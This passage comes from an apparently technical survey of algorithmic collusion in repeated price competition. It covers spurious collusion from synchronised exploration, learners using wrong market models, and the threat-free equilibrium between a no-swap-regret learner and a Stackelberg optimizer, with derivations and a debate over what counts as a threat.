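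Applying the test for spurious collusion takes care here because the rival is still learning. If one seller switched to 0.40 for good, the other would soon do the same, and both would earn 0.144 instead of 0.192. A seller that knew its rival's program could do better by charging 0.40 in just under a quarter of the rounds in which the rival charges 0.80, and matching the rival's price in all other rounds. The rival would keep charging 0.80 because its average profit at that price would stay slightly above the 0.144 it earns at 0.40. The undercutting seller would average almost 0.204 a round. Changing its algorithm could therefore raise its profit, but only by about 6%, while a single undetected cut would earn 25% more.

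Hansen and colleagues tested two programs that chose among 91 prices under noisy demand. After two million rounds, prices were at the monopoly level when noise was low. When noise was high, random variation in profits made the two programs' price experiments diverge, and prices ended at the competitive level. Programs that instead picked a random price 1% of the time reached competitive prices at every noise level.

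Hansen and colleagues also looked for this pattern in data on 830 popular Amazon products from 2014 and 2015. The two leading sellers charged more relative to other sellers where demand was steadiest, judging by how regularly new reviews appeared. This fits the theory, but the researchers could not observe the sellers' costs or algorithms, and they do not claim that correlated experiments were the cause.

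High prices of this kind may also be fragile. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) tested several learning methods that use only the seller's own profit data. UCB produced high prices when every seller used the same version of it, but prices quickly became competitive when sellers used different methods, and the effect was much weaker with more than three sellers. Competitors that buy their software from the same vendor might still meet these conditions.

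Programs that explore at random can also synchronise. Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza studied memoryless Q-learning programs in a prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the table above. According to Calvano and colleagues, the programs should have learned to defect, but with little exploration they alternated between cooperation and defection.

In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) explain the cycle in terms of prices. While both sellers charge the high price, their estimates for it rise. Eventually one tries the low price and earns more, and soon both charge it. Both then earn little, so their estimates for the low price fall. Their estimates for the high price don't change, because neither seller is charging it. When the estimates for the low price drop below those for the high price, both sellers return to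 the high price at about the same time.

This explanation requires the sellers to change their prices at the same time. Conjeaud and colleagues tested it by letting two sellers reprice at random times and varying the probability that they did so together. When memoryless programs always repriced together, they earned far more than competitive profits, provided they explored little. When they never repriced together, their profits were close to competitive. In a further experiment, the programs repriced together for 100,000 updates and then separately. Once they repriced separately, a seller that returned to the high price found its rival still charging the low one, so the high price was no longer worth charging. Both sellers ended up charging the low price most of the time.

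Genuine collusion was harder to disrupt. Conjeaud and colleagues repeated the experiment with programs with memory, in the market that Calvano and colleagues used in 2020. Programs that could see the rival's current price still earned high profits and punished price cuts, even when they never repriced at the same time. When programs could see only the rival's average price since their own last update, punishment almost disappeared, and profits were barely above those of programs that priced at random. These results come from ten runs per setting, but they suggest that staggered repricing removes spurious collusion and leaves some genuine collusion.

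### A wrong model of the market

Besides experimenting together, the UCB sellers treat profit as if it depended only on the price they set, so they attribute the effect of the rival's price to their own price. Several other studies examine programs that reach high prices because they rely on wrong assumptions about the market.

John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes compared programs that learn only from the profit they earned at the price they charged (partial feedback) with programs that also calculate what every other price would have earned in that round (full feedback). Full feedback would immediately correct the zero in the two-price table above, since a seller that knows its rival charged 1 can calculate that 0.99 would have earned 0.99. Chica and colleagues report that in this study, partial feedback could sustain prices near the monopoly level, whereas programs with full feedback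 priced competitively.

Full feedback requires the program to know enough about customers to calculate the profits it would have earned at other prices. Calvano and colleagues point out that Asker and his co-authors also instructed these programs to expect rivals to behave competitively. Genuine collusion still emerged in settings where it was feasible, so fuller feedback seems to protect against high prices caused by mistakes, but not those sustained by threats.

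Cho and Williams (2024), in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, set out to exclude every means of colluding. Their two sellers do not communicate, and they maximise only the current round's profit, so no punishment could influence them. Each seller considers two models of its rival's price, one in which that price does not depend on the seller's own and one in which it is a linear function of the seller's own. The seller gives each model a weight, charges the weighted average of the prices that would maximise its current profit under each, and updates both the models and the weights as new data arrive.

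The second model can make the monopoly price look best. Suppose a seller has no costs and sells A − Bp + Cr units when it charges p and its rival charges r. If the seller believes its rival will always match its price, it expects to sell A − (B − C)p units. Its expected profit is then highest at p = A/(2(B − C)), which is the price a cartel would choose. With the demand figures from Hansen and colleagues, this price is 0.80.

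Sellers come to believe this by accident, when small independent shocks to their prices occasionally push both in the same direction for a while. Each seller then estimates that its rival follows its price changes, so it raises its price. Because both do this, the data seem to confirm the belief, and prices climb rapidly to near the monopoly level. Once prices stop rising, the correlation fades, and independent shocks gradually bring them back down. Cho and Williams prove that competitive pricing is the only stable resting point, but these episodes keep recurring unless both sellers use only the model in which the rival ignores them.

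Such an episode looks much like a cartel breaking down in a price war when plotted on a chart, although no seller is punishing another. Cho and Williams conclude that coordinated price increases by algorithms are not evidence of collusion unless there is other evidence, such as inside information about the algorithms.

Apparent punishment can be hard to interpret. Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin found that Q-learning programs of the kind used in the 2020 experiment punished price increases as well as price cuts. Conjeaud and colleagues add that this happened even when the programs had learned prices below the competitive level, which suggests that some apparent retaliation is a reaction to any unfamiliar price. Calvano and colleagues reply that such collusion is still genuine, since the classic threat to charge competitive prices forever also applies to any departure from the agreed price.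 But they find it puzzling that programs would learn this by trial and error.

*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* considers whether a seller would want to keep using a wrong model. Its sellers estimate demand from past sales, choose the price that looks most profitable, and add a small random change to it to keep learning. "Oblivious" sellers ignore rivals' prices when they estimate demand, and "informed" sellers include them.

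If all sellers are oblivious and their random exploration fades over time, average prices can settle almost anywhere from roughly competitive to nearly monopolistic, depending on chance. In simulations with two sellers, most runs ended above the competitive level when both explored equally, but prices clustered around that level when one explored much more than the other. The seller that explored more also learned to respond almost optimally to its rival, while the other kept losing profit.

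The paper argues that this gives each seller a reason to explore more than its rivals. If no seller's exploration fades, prices become competitive, but all of them keep paying for experiments. The proof requires exploration to be strong relative to rivals' influence on demand, though simulations gave the same result when this condition failed. Informed sellers reach competitive prices without the permanent cost of experimenting. The paper therefore predicts that profit-seeking sellers will take rivals' prices into account, and it describes high prices among oblivious sellers as "failures to learn."

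This argument compares informed sellers only with oblivious sellers that never stop exploring. Two oblivious sellers that both explore little might, by chance, settle near the monopoly price and earn more than competitive profits. The paper does not prove that either would gain by becoming informed.

### High prices without punishment

Chica and colleagues show exactly when a high price is a mistake for programs that have finished learning. They define naive collusion as a pair of rules under which both sellers charge the same high price whatever happened in the previous round, and prove that it is a Nash equilibrium only if that price is an equilibrium of the stage game.

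A naive rival does not respond to being undercut. In the Bertrand game, a seller that keeps charging 1 alongside such a rival earns 0.50 a round, which is worth 10 in total at δ = 0.95. If it charges 0.99 in every round, it earns nearly twice as much, worth 19.8. A seller that optimises would keep the high price only if no other price earned more in a single round, in which case the high price would be competitive.

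Chica and colleagues show that learning can also produce the permanent-punishment scheme from the folk theorem, which is an equilibrium for patient sellers. As long as nobody deviates, prices are the same as under naive collusion, so an observer could not distinguish the two from market data alone. But a seller would lose by undercutting under the punishment scheme and gain by it under naive collusion.

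This supports the standard account of collusion, because without the punishment, charging the high price is a mistake rather than an equilibrium. However, the result about naive collusion applies only to sellers whose rules have stopped changing. A program that was still learning would earn nothing at a price of 1 once its rival charged 0.99, so its estimate of the profit from that price would fall and it would eventually charge less. Undercutting such a program therefore has consequences for the rival, even though nobody designed the program to retaliate.

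### The claim that high prices need threats or errors

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe a standard economic intuition, which they attribute to Harrington and to the 2020 paper by Calvano and colleagues. It applies when sellers are free to undercut one another, which they are not if, for example, the law sets a minimum price. The intuition is that if prices stay above the competitive level, either some seller's algorithm threatens to punish undercutting or some seller could earn more by deploying a different algorithm.

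Better algorithms do seem to exploit high prices that come from errors. Conjeaud and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Abada, Lambin and a co-author in which more advanced algorithms earned more than Q-learning programs without colluding. Sellers lose money by making these errors, so if they can be expected to fix them, a regulator could concentrate on threats.

Harrington's definition of collusion determines only which high prices count as collusion, so it does not imply that high prices require either threats or errors. Suppose two profit-maximising sellers used algorithms that kept prices high without any threat. This would not be collusion under Harrington's definition, but this one case would refute the claim that high prices require threats or errors. No number of experiments with particular programs could prove the claim, because it covers every possible pair of algorithms.

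## An equilibrium with high prices and no encoded threats

In 2024, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found a counterexample to the claim that high prices require threats or errors. They presented it in 2025 at ITCS, a theoretical computer science conference.

According to Quanta Magazine, two of the researchers, Natalie Collina and Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran, came across this equilibrium while studying which pricing strategy earns the most against a no-swap-regret algorithm. The best strategy draws a price from the same distribution in every round, with a surprisingly large chance of charging a very high price. At first they thought this had little to do with real markets, because they expected the seller using the no-swap-regret algorithm to replace it after noticing that its rival was profiting at its expense. They later realised that no replacement would earn that seller more.

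### The learner and the optimizer

The first seller to enter the market, called the learner, deploys a no-regret algorithm. The second seller, called the optimizer, then chooses whatever pricing earns it the most against that algorithm.

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes it and best responds. Here the optimizer is the leader, even though it enters the market after the learner has deployed its algorithm, because once pricing begins it can settle on one price distribution and keep it while the learner's algorithm adapts. The optimizer plays the Stackelberg leader strategy, which is the best distribution to commit to when the rival will best respond.

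High prices would be unsurprising if the first seller could commit to any algorithm, because it could encode an explicit threat. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give an example on a grid of one-cent steps. The first seller charges 0.99 for almost half of the rounds and expects the second to charge 1 and sell nothing. The first seller then charges 1 for the remaining rounds and lets the second take the market at 0.99. If the second seller undercuts too early, the first charges 0.01 until the end. The second seller does best by complying, and the first earns about 0.49 a round. The theorem concerns a first seller whose algorithm encodes no such threat.

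### Why the learner ends up best responding

Suppose the optimizer draws its price from the same distribution in every round. Each price the learner could charge then has a fixed expected profit. Let g be the difference between the highest of these profits and the next highest. Every round in which the learner charges anything other than a best price adds at least g to its regret. If its total regret after T rounds is at most r(T), then

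share of rounds without a best price ≤ r(T) / (g·T).

For a no-regret algorithm, r(T)/T shrinks towards zero while g stays fixed, so the learner charges a best price in all but a vanishing share of rounds. It only needs to learn which prices are profitable, not what the optimizer is doing. The argument relies only on the regret guarantee, so it covers every no-regret algorithm, including no-swap-regret algorithms.

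### Random pricing is already profitable

The optimizer can benefit from this even with a simple distribution. Suppose it picks every price with equal probability. To simplify the calculation, the derivation below lets prices take any value between 0 and 1.

If the learner charges x, it makes the sale whenever the optimizer's price is higher, which happens with probability 1 − x. Its expected profit is x(1 − x), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 at x = 1/2. The optimizer then makes the sale when its price is below 1/2. This happens half the time, at an average price of 1/4, so the optimizer earns 1/8. The average price the buyer pays is the sum of the two profits, 3/8. The figures are almost identical on the one-cent grid, where competitive prices are at most 0.02, so buyers pay nearly twenty times the highest competitive price.

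This works even if the learner's price is not exactly 1/2. In the derivation, charging x instead of 1/2 costs the learner (x − 1/2)² a round. Exponential weights with a hundred prices guarantees regret of about 0.004 a round after a million rounds, so the learner's price is typically within about 0.07 of 1/2. The optimizer then still earns at least 0.09 a round.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove a cruder version that holds on every grid with at least 20 prices. The learner can earn at least 1/5 by charging about 1/2, so a price below 1/5 is never its best response. They count only the optimizer's profit from rounds in which its random price falls below 1/5, which comes to 6/625, or about 0.0096, a round.

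The constant 6/625 is less than half the competitive maximum of 0.02 on the one-cent grid, and it exceeds 2/k only if the grid has more than 208 prices. The theorem concerns what happens as the grid becomes finer, when 2/k shrinks towards zero while 6/625 stays fixed. On coarser grids, the evidence that prices are high comes from direct calculations like the one above.

The result about random pricing also covers optimizers that don't price at random. The average price is at least as high as the optimizer's profit, so prices are supra-competitive whenever the optimizer earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. This holds whether it searches for good prices by rough trial and error or plays a perfect best response.

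### Why the learner profits too

High prices would not last if the optimizer kept all the profit, because the learner would look for a better algorithm. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues rule this out with a short argument. Suppose the optimizer earns c a round on average. It must have charged c/2 or more in at least a fraction c/2 of the rounds. If it had done so less often, it would have earned less than

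(c/2)·1 + (1 − c/2)·(c/2) = c − c²/4,

even if it had made every sale, and this is below c.

The learner could have charged c/2 in every round. The optimizer's price was at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of rounds, and in each of those the learner would have made at least half the sales and earned at least c/4. That averages at least c²/8 a round. A no-regret learner does at least as well as any fixed price, so its average profit is at least c²/8, less an amount that vanishes over time.

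The bound is far from tight. With random pricing, c is 1/8, so it guarantees the learner only 1/512, although the learner actually earns 1/4. A second derivation with continuous prices gives a sharper relation. Suppose the learner earns ℓ a round. No fixed price p would have earned it more than ℓ, so the optimizer's price was above p in at most a fraction ℓ/p of the rounds. Adding up these fractions over all p from 0 to 1, and capping them at 1, shows that the optimizer's average price was at most ℓ + ℓ ln(1/ℓ). The buyer always pays the lower of the two prices, so the sellers' combined profit cannot be more than this. Subtracting the learner's profit gives

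optimizer's profit ≤ ℓ ln(1/ℓ).

An optimizer that earns 1/8 therefore leaves the learner at least 0.038, about twenty times what the first bound guarantees. The right-hand side is at most 1/e, or about 0.37, for every ℓ, so no strategy can earn the optimizer more than that per round against a no-regret learner. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* uses similar reasoning to limit the market price when one seller has no regret.

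### The best distribution to commit to

The optimizer can reach this limit of 0.37. It earns most when the learner charges a very high price, because it can then make sales at a wide range of prices by being cheaper. But the learner will charge a high price only if a lower one wouldn't earn more. The optimizer can arrange this by making high and low prices equally profitable for the learner.

The next derivation also uses continuous prices. The optimizer picks a number c between 0 and 1 and randomises its price so that, for every p from c to 1, the price is at least p with probability c/p. It therefore charges exactly 1 with probability c. A learner that charges any p between c and 1 makes the sale with probability c/p, so it earns p·(c/p) = c. Auction theorists call the optimizer's price distribution an equal-revenue distribution.

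Suppose the learner charges just below 1. It makes the sale only when the optimizer charges exactly 1, and it earns c. The optimizer makes the sale at every lower price. The probability density of its price at p is c/p², so it earns

∫ p·(c/p²) dp from c to 1 = c ln(1/c).

This is largest when ln(1/c) = 1, so c = 1/e. Each seller then earns 1/e, about 0.37, and the average price is 2/e, about 0.74. In 37% of rounds, the optimizer charges 1 and the learner makes the sale for slightly less. In the other 63%, the optimizer makes the sale at an average price of about 0.58.

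Other values of c also lead to high prices.

| c | Learner's profit | Optimizer's profit | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 0.37 (1/e) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

The optimizer can set c far from its best value and still earn more than 0.30. If the optimizer charges 1 too often, buyers pay even more, because the learner then makes more of the sales and charges close to 1.

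A learner that is exactly indifferent might not charge the price that is best for the optimizer. If the learner spread its prices evenly between 0.37 and 1, the optimizer would earn only 0.21, and the average price would be 0.58. The optimizer can prevent this by charging slightly lower prices at the lower end of its range and charging the top price slightly more often. The learner's only best response is then a price just below the top. Giving that price an advantage of 0.01 a round over the others reduces the optimizer's profit by about 0.01.

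Arunachaleswaran and colleagues used an existing algorithm to compute the Stackelberg leader strategy on grids of up to 200 prices, but did not solve the continuous version. Each seller's profit was approximately (k − 1)/(e·k), which is 0.364 on the one-cent grid and gives an average price of about 0.73. On that grid, every price from 0.36 to 0.98 was a best response for the learner, which closely matches the range in the derivation. The optimizer put a tiny extra weight on 0.99 so that 0.98 became the learner's only best response. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues have not proved that this pattern holds on every grid, and they leave an exact formula for the strategy as an open problem.

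### Why neither seller gains by switching

A static optimizer draws its price from the same distribution in every round, whatever algorithm the learner deploys, so the learner can do no better than charge a best response each time. Its no-regret algorithm already does this in almost every round, and the most it could gain by switching to another algorithm is its remaining regret.

The optimizer also has nothing to gain by switching algorithms, though this is harder to see. The learner charges 0.98 in almost every round, so in hindsight a fixed price of 0.97 would have made every sale. The optimizer's regret is therefore about 0.6 a round, considerably more than its profit. But regret is calculated with the learner's prices held fixed. If the optimizer's algorithm always charged 0.97, the learner's algorithm would move to 0.96, which is more profitable, and the optimizer would soon sell almost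 nothing.

That leaves more complicated plans, such as undercutting in short bursts or charging high prices for a while and then suddenly cutting them. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that against a no-swap-regret learner, no such plan can beat the Stackelberg leader strategy by more than a per-round gain that vanishes over time. Their proof groups the rounds by the learner's price. In the rounds where the learner charged 0.80, for example, the optimizer's prices form some distribution, and 0.80 must be close to a best response to it, since otherwise the learner could have gained by replacing every 0.80 with a better price. The optimizer therefore did about as well in those rounds as if it had committed to that distribution and the learner had best responded, which by definition earns it no more than the Stackelberg leader strategy would.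 The same is true for each of the learner's other prices, and therefore for the game as a whole.

Deng and colleagues also showed that, under a mild condition on the game, the optimizer can earn about this much against any no-regret learner. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) combines the two results and describes playing the Stackelberg leader strategy in every round as an asymptotic best response to a no-swap-regret learner.

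It follows that a no-swap-regret learner and a static optimizer form an approximate Nash equilibrium in algorithm space. Either seller could gain by choosing a different algorithm, but the gain per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. Each seller can choose from every possible algorithm, including ones that encode threats. Earlier work by Rohit Lamba and Sergey Zhuk also treated algorithms as commitments, but it restricted sellers to programs with only two internal states. The equilibrium also holds if both sellers choose their algorithms at the same time rather than one after the other.

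The theorem applies to any repeated game of this type. The pricing game is special because the Stackelberg leader strategy leads to high prices, while the Nash equilibria of the stage game do not. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues conclude that prices can be near the monopoly level even though both sellers optimise successfully and neither algorithm encodes a threat. They suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to expand. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, disputes that this is collusion but accepts that the two strategies form an equilibrium with high profits for both sellers.

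### Mean-based learners

The equilibrium theorem requires the learner to have no swap regret because, in some games, a rival can exploit a learner that has only no ordinary regret. Many common algorithms, including exponential weights, are mean-based, which means they almost never pick an action whose average profit over all past rounds is clearly below that of another action. These algorithms adapt slowly when a rival changes course because old rounds still count in the averages.

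Hartline explains the problem with an example based on the work of Deng and colleagues. The rival spends the first half of the game making one of the learner's actions look good, then changes its own action and profits until the learner's averages reflect the change. It earns about 1 a round, whereas the most it could earn by committing to a fixed distribution is 0. A no-swap-regret learner would respond to the change much sooner, because it evaluates each action over the rounds in which it used that action. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any algorithm without the no-swap-regret guarantee, a rival can earn substantially more in some game than the Stackelberg leader strategy would.

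An optimizer can gain little from this kind of manipulation in the Bertrand game. By the sharper relation derived above, it can earn at most 1/e a round against any no-regret learner, and a grid raises that limit by at most 1/k. The Stackelberg leader strategy earns 0.364 on the one-cent grid, so manipulating a learner with ordinary no-regret guarantees could add at most about 0.014. Exponential weights and a static optimizer are therefore also close to an equilibrium on this grid.

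Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if both sellers use mean-based no-regret algorithms, prices eventually become competitive. The reasoning is the same as for Nash equilibria of the stage game. Both algorithms learn to stop charging 1, then the next price down, and so on down the grid. A seller using exponential weights can therefore end up charging close to 1 against a static optimizer but close to zero against another seller using the same algorithm.

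The proof gives an enormous bound on how long this takes. Each step down the price grid multiplies the bound by k³, where k is the number of prices, so the total is of order k^(3k)·√(T log k) rounds. With 20 prices, k^(3k) is 20^60, or about 10^78. The bound also grows with the length of the game, T, so it guarantees competitive prices by the end only if the game lasts more than 10^156 rounds. The bound is useless as a practical forecast, since exponential weights needed at most a million rounds in the simulations for *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*.

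Bichler and colleagues prove a similar convergence result for mean-based algorithms in Bertrand markets with all-or-nothing, linear and logit demand. The result covers algorithms that receive only their own profit as feedback after each round, which is often all a real seller can observe.

The no-regret guarantee alone does not ensure competitive prices, even when one seller meets the stricter no-swap-regret standard. In *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners*, Maiti, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that there is a pair of learners, one no-swap-regret and one no-regret, that can keep prices high. In the 2024 equilibrium, by contrast, the optimizer has a lot of regret. The 2026 paper proves only that such a pair exists, and leaves open whether every no-swap-regret algorithm has a no-regret rival that would keep prices high against it.

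### Customers who react gradually

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues extend both profit guarantees to the logit rule, under which a more expensive seller keeps some customers. An optimizer that sets prices at random earns at least 1/128 a round against any no-regret learner, however sharply customers react to price differences (the parameter τ). If the optimizer earns c, the learner again earns at least c²/8.

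How impressive this is depends on τ. The competitive price, about 2/τ on a fine grid, is below 1/128 only if τ is more than 256. At lower values of τ, a profit of 1/128 does not show that prices are above the competitive level. The paper therefore presents the logit result as an extension for markets with sufficiently large τ.

A derivation for τ = 10 suggests that the effect is not limited to such markets. The competitive price is then about 0.20, and each seller earns about 0.10. If the optimizer charges 0.59 in every round, the learner's best response is about 0.46. The optimizer then earns 0.13, the learner earns 0.36, and the average price is 0.49. Both sellers earn more than under competition, and the optimizer doesn't need to randomise. It would earn nearly as much, about 0.12, by charging 1 in every round, which would raise the average price to 0.83.

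This simple approach fails in the Bertrand game, where a seller with a fixed high price loses every customer when its rival undercuts it. Under the logit rule, the optimizer keeps some customers even when the learner is cheaper, so it can lead prices upwards while giving up little profit.

### How much depends on the other assumptions

The theorem assumes that total demand is fixed at one unit whatever the price, but its derivation also works if demand falls as the price rises, provided that a lone seller's profit increases steadily up to the monopoly price. Choosing a price is then equivalent to choosing the profit a lone seller would earn at that price. The seller who chooses the lower profit has the lower price, makes the sale and earns that profit, as in the original game. Each seller therefore earns 1/e of the monopoly profit. For example, if buyers want 1 − p units at price p, a monopolist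 would charge 0.50 and earn 0.25, and each of the two sellers would earn about 0.09.

Production costs do not have to be zero or equal either. Maiti and colleagues show that a no-swap-regret learner and a no-regret learner can each earn a fixed fraction of their monopoly profits when one seller has higher costs than the other. This result holds for at least some costs when demand is fixed.

The model also lets each seller see its rival's whole price distribution after every round. The learner could manage with less information, because some no-regret algorithms need only their own profit from the price they charged, and the results of Deng and colleagues cover these as well. These algorithms usually learn more slowly, since they have to try a price to find out how profitable it is.

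Learning time is a more serious limitation, because the guarantees apply to long games. Suppose the optimizer gives the intended price an advantage of 0.01 a round over every other price on the one-cent grid. An exponential-weights learner tuned for a million rounds would give almost all its weight to that price after roughly 400,000 rounds, which is about nine months if the sellers reprice every minute and more than 45 years if they reprice hourly. A smaller advantage would reduce the optimizer's profit by less but would take the learner longer to detect. The model also adds up profits without discounting, so it gives no weight to how soon the high profits arrive.

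The number of sellers matters most. Maiti and colleagues prove that in a market with three or more sellers, two no-swap-regret learners are enough to hold every seller's profit to about the competitive level, whatever the others do. An optimizer that can keep prices high against one such learner therefore cannot do so against two. Ordinary no-regret learners also limit prices, though less strictly. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* shows that if M sellers have no regret, the long-run average price on a fine grid is at most M/e^(M−1), whatever strategies the remaining sellers use. This bound is 0.74 with two such sellers, 0.41 with three and 0.09 with five.

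## Whether that equilibrium is really free of threats

The equilibrium between the learner and the optimizer needs no explicitly encoded threat, meaning a rule to retaliate if the rival departs from a given price path. But the learner reacts to the optimizer's prices, and without that reaction the optimizer would undercut the learner. Whether the equilibrium is free of threats therefore depends on whether ordinary adaptation can be a threat.

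### What happens if the optimizer undercuts

The optimizer cannot threaten the learner, because it never responds to the learner's prices. It also doesn't need to deter the learner, because on the one-cent grid its price distribution makes every price from 0.36 to 0.98 about equally profitable for the learner. Within that range, a learner that charged less would make more sales but about the same profit.

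However, the optimizer could gain a lot in the short run by undercutting. It earns about 0.36 a round while the learner charges 0.98. If it charged 0.97 in every round, it would make every sale and earn 0.97 a round until the learner adapted.

Suppose the learner uses exponential weights, and for 500,000 rounds the optimizer has made 0.98 more profitable for the learner than any other price by 0.01 a round. In the learner's records, 0.98 then leads by 5,000 in total profit. Once the optimizer starts charging 0.97, the learner earns nothing at 0.98 but would earn 0.96 a round at 0.96, so 0.96 takes the lead after about 5,200 rounds. By then the optimizer has earned about 3,200 more than it normally would, which equals its normal earnings over 9,000 rounds. But it now sells almost nothing at 0.97, so it has to cut its price again.

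An optimizer that kept undercutting the learner would end up worse off. Suppose it undercut from the first round and left the learner with almost nothing. A no-regret learner earns that little only when its rival's prices are low. Under the regret bound for exponential weights, the optimizer would therefore earn at most about 0.18 a round over ten thousand rounds, and at most about 0.03 a round over a million.

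Harrington bases collusion on a causal link between a firm's price today and its rivals' later prices, under which "low prices beget unfavorable future conduct from other firms." The learner's behaviour seems to fit, because its price stays high as long as the optimizer keeps to its distribution. If the optimizer undercuts, the learner's price falls and the optimizer's extra profit disappears.

This is an inference from reading Harrington's article alongside the 2024 theorem, and the researchers closest to the question describe the equilibrium differently. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues write that no-swap-regret algorithms seem not to encode threats. Hartline disagrees with them about whether the definition of collusion should change, but he too contrasts this equilibrium with those that rely on threats such as tit-for-tat.

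The question is difficult partly because "threat" can mean a retaliation rule in the code, retaliation that costs the punisher, or any response that makes undercutting unprofitable.

### A retaliation rule in the code

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues use the narrowest of these meanings. The code for a grim trigger, the permanent-punishment scheme from the folk theorem, contains an instruction to charge 0.01 forever once the rival charges less than 1. Exponential weights has no such instruction. It adds up what each price would have earned and most often charges the one with the highest total. The same calculation lowers its price after a rival's cut and after a fall in demand.

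An algorithm can guarantee no swap regret and still contain a retaliation rule. A programmer could add a ten-round price war after each undercut, up to some limit, and swap regret would still vanish as long as the price wars took up a vanishing share of the game. But one algorithm without a threat is enough for the theorem to provide a counterexample, and the standard no-swap-regret algorithms contain no threats.

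This meaning is harder to apply to programs that learn their own rules. Hartline points out that the source code of the Q-learning programs in the 2020 experiment would contain no sign of intent to collude. Checking whether a program uses its rival's past prices is not enough either. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) showed that programs can learn reward-punishment schemes that do not depend on the rival's actions, because a program that departs from the high price punishes itself.

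Sellers' behaviour can also be misleading. In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) constructed an example with two sellers and two prices. Both sellers normally charge the high price. Seller A does not respond when B undercuts it, but after undercutting B, it charges the low price once more. Seller B charges the low price after A undercuts it. After a round in which both charge the low price, both return to the high one.

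If a researcher forces A to cut its price, B cuts its own, both prices recover, and A loses money unless it heavily discounts the future. This looks like a reward-punishment scheme, but the two rules are not an equilibrium, because B could undercut A in every round and A would never respond. A forced cut by one seller therefore shows only how the other responds. The same caution applies to the 2024 equilibrium, where a forced cut by the optimizer would eventually lower the learner's price, but a cut by the learner would leave the optimizer's distribution unchanged.

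### Retaliation that costs the punisher

Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion: A critical review*, distinguishes costly from non-costly punishment. Punishment is costly if the punisher charges less than the price that would earn it the most in the short term, given what its rivals charge. Dorner's example is the grim trigger. If a rival undercut to 0.99 and stayed there, a seller that punished it by charging 0.01 would earn 0.01 a round, when a price of 0.98 would have earned 0.98. (The cost disappears if the rival also drops to 0.01.)

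Non-costly punishment is the most profitable reply to a rival's price cut. Dorner doubts that it counts as punishment, since any selfish competitor would do the same. It still gives the rival a reason not to cut its price, but that reason can be much weaker than under costly punishment.

The learner's reaction isn't costly, since 0.96 is its most profitable reply to 0.97. The no-swap-regret guarantee also rules out frequent costly punishment. If the learner charged 0.01 whenever its rival charged 0.97, each of those rounds would add about 0.95 to its swap regret, so it could do this in only a vanishing share of rounds.

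Dorner warns that most fully competitive markets also show non-costly punishment, because firms reach competitive prices by repeatedly undercutting one another. In the logit version of the pricing game, for example, both sellers charge about 0.20 in the competitive equilibrium when τ is 10. If one cut its price to 0.10, the other's most profitable reply would be to lower its own to about 0.16, even though both had been competing all along. Dorner therefore regards only costly punishment as strong evidence that firms are trying to collude.

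But non-costly punishment may sometimes be enough to sustain tacit collusion. Where there is no costly punishment, Dorner suggests looking for other signs, such as firms forgoing price cuts that would obviously raise their short-term profits. The optimizer does this, earning about 0.36 a round when 0.97 is available. The learner does not, because 0.98 is already its most profitable price, but it deters the optimizer from making such cuts.

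### Any response that makes undercutting unprofitable

In its widest sense, a threat is any response to a detected undercut that costs the seller more in later profit than it gained at once. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (Banerjee, 2023) applies the basic logic of repeated games to a model of repeated pricing and states that high prices can last only if a detected undercut brings such a response. The learner's adaptation has this effect, so it is a threat in this sense.

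But this meaning makes the claim that high prices require threats or errors true by definition. If a seller could gain in a single round by undercutting, but keeps its price high because it is optimising over the whole game, then something must make undercutting unprofitable later. If anything that does so counts as a threat, no counterexample is possible. The 2024 theorem is therefore a discovery only if "threat" means something narrower.

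A response also has to deter the right price cuts. The forced-deviation test in the 2020 experiment covered only one-round price cuts, and researchers have since questioned whether the price wars that followed protect high prices. One reason for doubt is that price increases also set off price wars, as Epivent and Lambin found in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (2024).

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced the price wars that follow price increases and offered an explanation for them. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in the market from the 2020 experiment, stopped the learning, and forced one program in each pair to raise its price to the monopoly level for one round. The rival cut its price in 960 pairs, on average from about 1.78 to 1.51, and prices then returned to their old pattern.

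In 914 of the pairs, the two programs' rules led to the same pattern of prices from all 225 possible situations. Prices in these pairs would recover from any disturbance, so their recovery after an undercut is not evidence of a rule that singles out undercutting. The programs' tables were large enough to hold such a rule, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote punishment schemes into identical tables by hand.

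They then calculated the most profitable way to exploit each program's fixed rule. A one-round price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, much as in the 2020 experiment, but the best long-run plan raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Calvano and colleagues had found that about half of their pairs played best responses, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret that figure as covering only one-step departures from the programs' usual behaviour. When they trained five more pairs until their rules stabilised, as in the original experiment, the average gain was still 10.4%. These gains depend on the exploited program never resuming learning, so a real seller might not be able to keep them.

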